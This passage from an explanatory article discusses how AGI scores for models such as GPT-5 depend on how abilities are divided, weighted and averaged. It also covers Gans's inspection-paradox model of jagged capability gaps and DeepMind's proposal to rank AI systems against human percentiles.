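A more serious objection is that whether a model scores zero can depend on how the tester divides up the abilities. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 would have become a single score of 20. The plain average would have risen from 57 to 61, but the coherence measure from 24 to about 54.

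Dividing abilities more finely lowers the score instead. GPT-5's score of 60 for auditory processing combines a perfect score for recognising speech with zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. The geometric mean of these narrower skills is close to 0. Fourati concludes that even 24 is too high. However, almost any system will score zero on something if the list of skills is long enough, so the result may depend more on the length of the list than on the system.

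The tester also has to decide which abilities to leave out. The theory behind the ten abilities lists 16 broad abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and movement. If GPT-5 were given a zero on each of those six, its average would fall to 36. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 0.5 out of 1.

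#### Changing the difficulty

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks that Google used to compare four models in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67. Two of the benchmarks are sets of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 94% of the problems in AIME 2025 but 1% of those in MathArena Apex. Mathematics therefore appears to be either one of its best abilities or one it almost lacks, depending on which set the tester uses. Removing MathArena Apex raises GPT-5.1's geometric mean from 40 to 50.

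The kind of average used can also change which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). Much of the difference comes from a test of reading computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%.

#### Changing the weights

Reynolds argues that the ten abilities should not count equally, because being unable to retain anything is a more basic deficit than being slow. Reynolds proposes basing the weights on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, then adjusting them for which abilities the others depend on. In an illustrative set of weights, reasoning counts for 14% and speed for 6%.

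These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 64. Memory storage counts for 7%, less than under equal weighting, so the weakness that prompted the complaint lowers the score less. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and recommends reporting both scores.

These disagreements matter less as a system nears the goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition of AGI requires parity across the whole profile. A system with 100 on every ability would score 100 under any weights and any value of p.

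### How often users meet the gaps

None of these scores takes account of what people use a system for. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this mathematically. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI system has the right answer only at scattered points. Between these points it estimates, and its average squared error in each gap is proportional to the gap's length.

Suppose there are two gaps, of lengths 2 and 8. Their average length is 5. But if users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, 80% of them fall in the longer gap, so the average user is in a gap of length

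0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8.

Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. People who arrive at a bus stop at random times wait longer than the average gap between buses would suggest, because more of them arrive during the long gaps.

For any set of gaps, the share of tasks that fall in gap i is its length xᵢ divided by the total length. The average gap that users experience is therefore

Σ xᵢ² / Σ xᵢ = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ(1 + CV²).

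The squared CV is the proportion by which the users' average exceeds the plain average. In the example the CV is 0.6, so its square is 0.36, and the users' average is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. A buyer who could tolerate an average gap of up to 6 would accept this system based on its plain average of 5, but would find the gap too large in use.

#### More knowledge, same unevenness

If a developer makes the known points twice as dense everywhere, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4. The average gap that users experience halves to 3.4, but the CV is still 0.6. When the points are scattered at random, the CV is 1 at any density, and the average gap users experience is twice the overall average. Gans suggests that this helps explain why larger models score better on benchmarks and still fail in surprising places.

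This result depends on new knowledge arriving in the same random pattern as the old. Suppose the developer can add only one point to the original line. Placing it in the middle of the long gap leaves gaps of 2, 4 and 4, with an experienced average of 3.6, while placing it in the middle of the short gap leaves gaps of 1, 1 and 8, with an experienced average of 6.6. The plain average is 3.3 in both cases, so a benchmark that counts every gap equally gives developers no reason to work on the long gap rather than the short one.

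#### Publishing the CV of error

Gans proposes that benchmark reports include a measure of how much error varies between domains, such as the coefficient of variation (CV), alongside the mean score. Where usage data exist, the reports should also give an average weighted by how often people use the model for each kind of task.

The formula above uses the CV of gap lengths, whereas the proposal uses the CV of error rates. Gans therefore presents it as a warning sign and not an estimate, and says that it is informative when the domains with more errors also take up more of the task space. The general relation is

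experienced error = μ(1 + r × CV of errors × CV of usage),

where r is the correlation between error and usage across domains. The factor becomes 1 + CV² only when usage is exactly proportional to error. If a model errs on 2% of tasks in one domain and 8% in another, its users experience an error rate of 6.8% when four-fifths of their tasks are in the worse domain, 5% when they use both equally, and 3.2% when four-fifths are in the better one. The CV is 0.6 in all three cases.

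If usage of the new version in the 20-category example were proportional to error, users would experience an error of 38%, and more than a third of all tasks would fall in the category where the model is nearly useless. Users who notice the failure will probably take those tasks elsewhere, and if they all do, they would experience an error of 8%. Gans also warns that two sets of gaps can have the same mean and CV even though only one includes rare, enormous gaps.

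#### Other definitions of jaggedness

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) attribute jaggedness to training that concentrates on a few abilities. They describe their measure as normalised, but their formula is the plain variance of the gains in each ability. If scaling doubles every gain, their measure therefore rises while the coefficient of variation (CV) stays the same.

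*GENSTRAT* (2026) measures unevenness between similar tasks, which is closer to what surprises users. It predicts a model's strength in each of many strategy games from its results in games with similar features, then scores the model's jaggedness by how far its actual results differ from the predictions. The scores are noisy. When the researchers split each game's results at random into two halves and ranked nine models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57, although the same model was the most jagged in both.

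### Comparing systems with people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed scoring AI systems by comparing them with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties to compare: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

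Converting scores to percentiles among adults puts all ten faculties in the same unit but changes the distances between scores. If nearly all adults get at least 96% on an easy task, a system with 95% will rank near the bottom. On a task as hard as MathArena Apex, where most adults would probably solve nothing, a system could rank above the median by solving 1%. Percentiles also stop at 100, so a system that already beats everyone can't raise its score.

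Burnell and colleagues check whether a system is above the human median on all ten faculties, rather than combining them into one number. This sets a minimum standard for each faculty, and many people would not meet all ten, because their abilities are uneven too. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but it must be below half. To judge whether an AI system is unusually jagged, a tester would also need to measure how jagged individual people are.

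The framework's published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests have large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition, and that many good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a $200,000 contest for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps. Burnell and colleagues also want each score reported with its uncertainty, because a system can give very different answers to the same question and a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure.

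### When the shape stays the same

A system may do well in a test only because conditions are favourable. Reynolds proposes repeating the test under changed conditions, such as after a delay, with reworded questions or without outside tools, and comparing the new profile with the original. The *profile stability index* is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the original and repeat scores, averaged over the changes in conditions. An index of 0.85 or more indicates a robust profile.

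If every score halves, for example from 80, 75, 70 and 85 to 40, 37.5, 35 and 42.5, the correlation and the index are both still 1. Reynolds recognises this problem and also checks the overall level of the scores by dividing the new average by the old one, which gives 0.5 here.

The two numbers together can still fail to reveal the complete loss of one ability. In one of Reynolds's illustrative profiles, the ten scores run from 45 for memory storage to 90 for speed. If memory storage falls to 0 and nothing else changes, both numbers still look reassuring. The index is 0.95, because memory storage is still the weakest ability, and the check on level gives 0.94.

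Researchers also disagree about whether to test a system with its tools. Reynolds wants scores that don't drop when the tools are removed, because a model that looks up its notes may have learned nothing. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, since that is what people use. GPT-5 with a built-in notebook might therefore show no memory in one profile and some in the other.

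### What a disputed list can still show

Some pairs of models rank in the same order whichever average is used. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its score is at least as high under every weighted average and every generalised mean. Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 benchmarks. The order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on which average is used, so anyone who claims that either is better overall needs to justify their choice of average.

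Even a clear win applies only to the abilities on the list. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, a weakness that neither the ten abilities nor the 17 benchmarks would reveal. A broad index can also underrate a specialized model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes the research group Epoch AI's warning that narrow models may score low on its capabilities index "despite being very capable within their domain".

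*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends a set of separate measures, each with a stated purpose, over a single measure of progress. For many decisions, one score in a profile is enough. For example, a company that wants an assistant to remember its customers' preferences can tell from GPT-5's score of 0 for memory storage that the model would need a separate memory tool. The company doesn't have to settle which abilities make up general intelligence.
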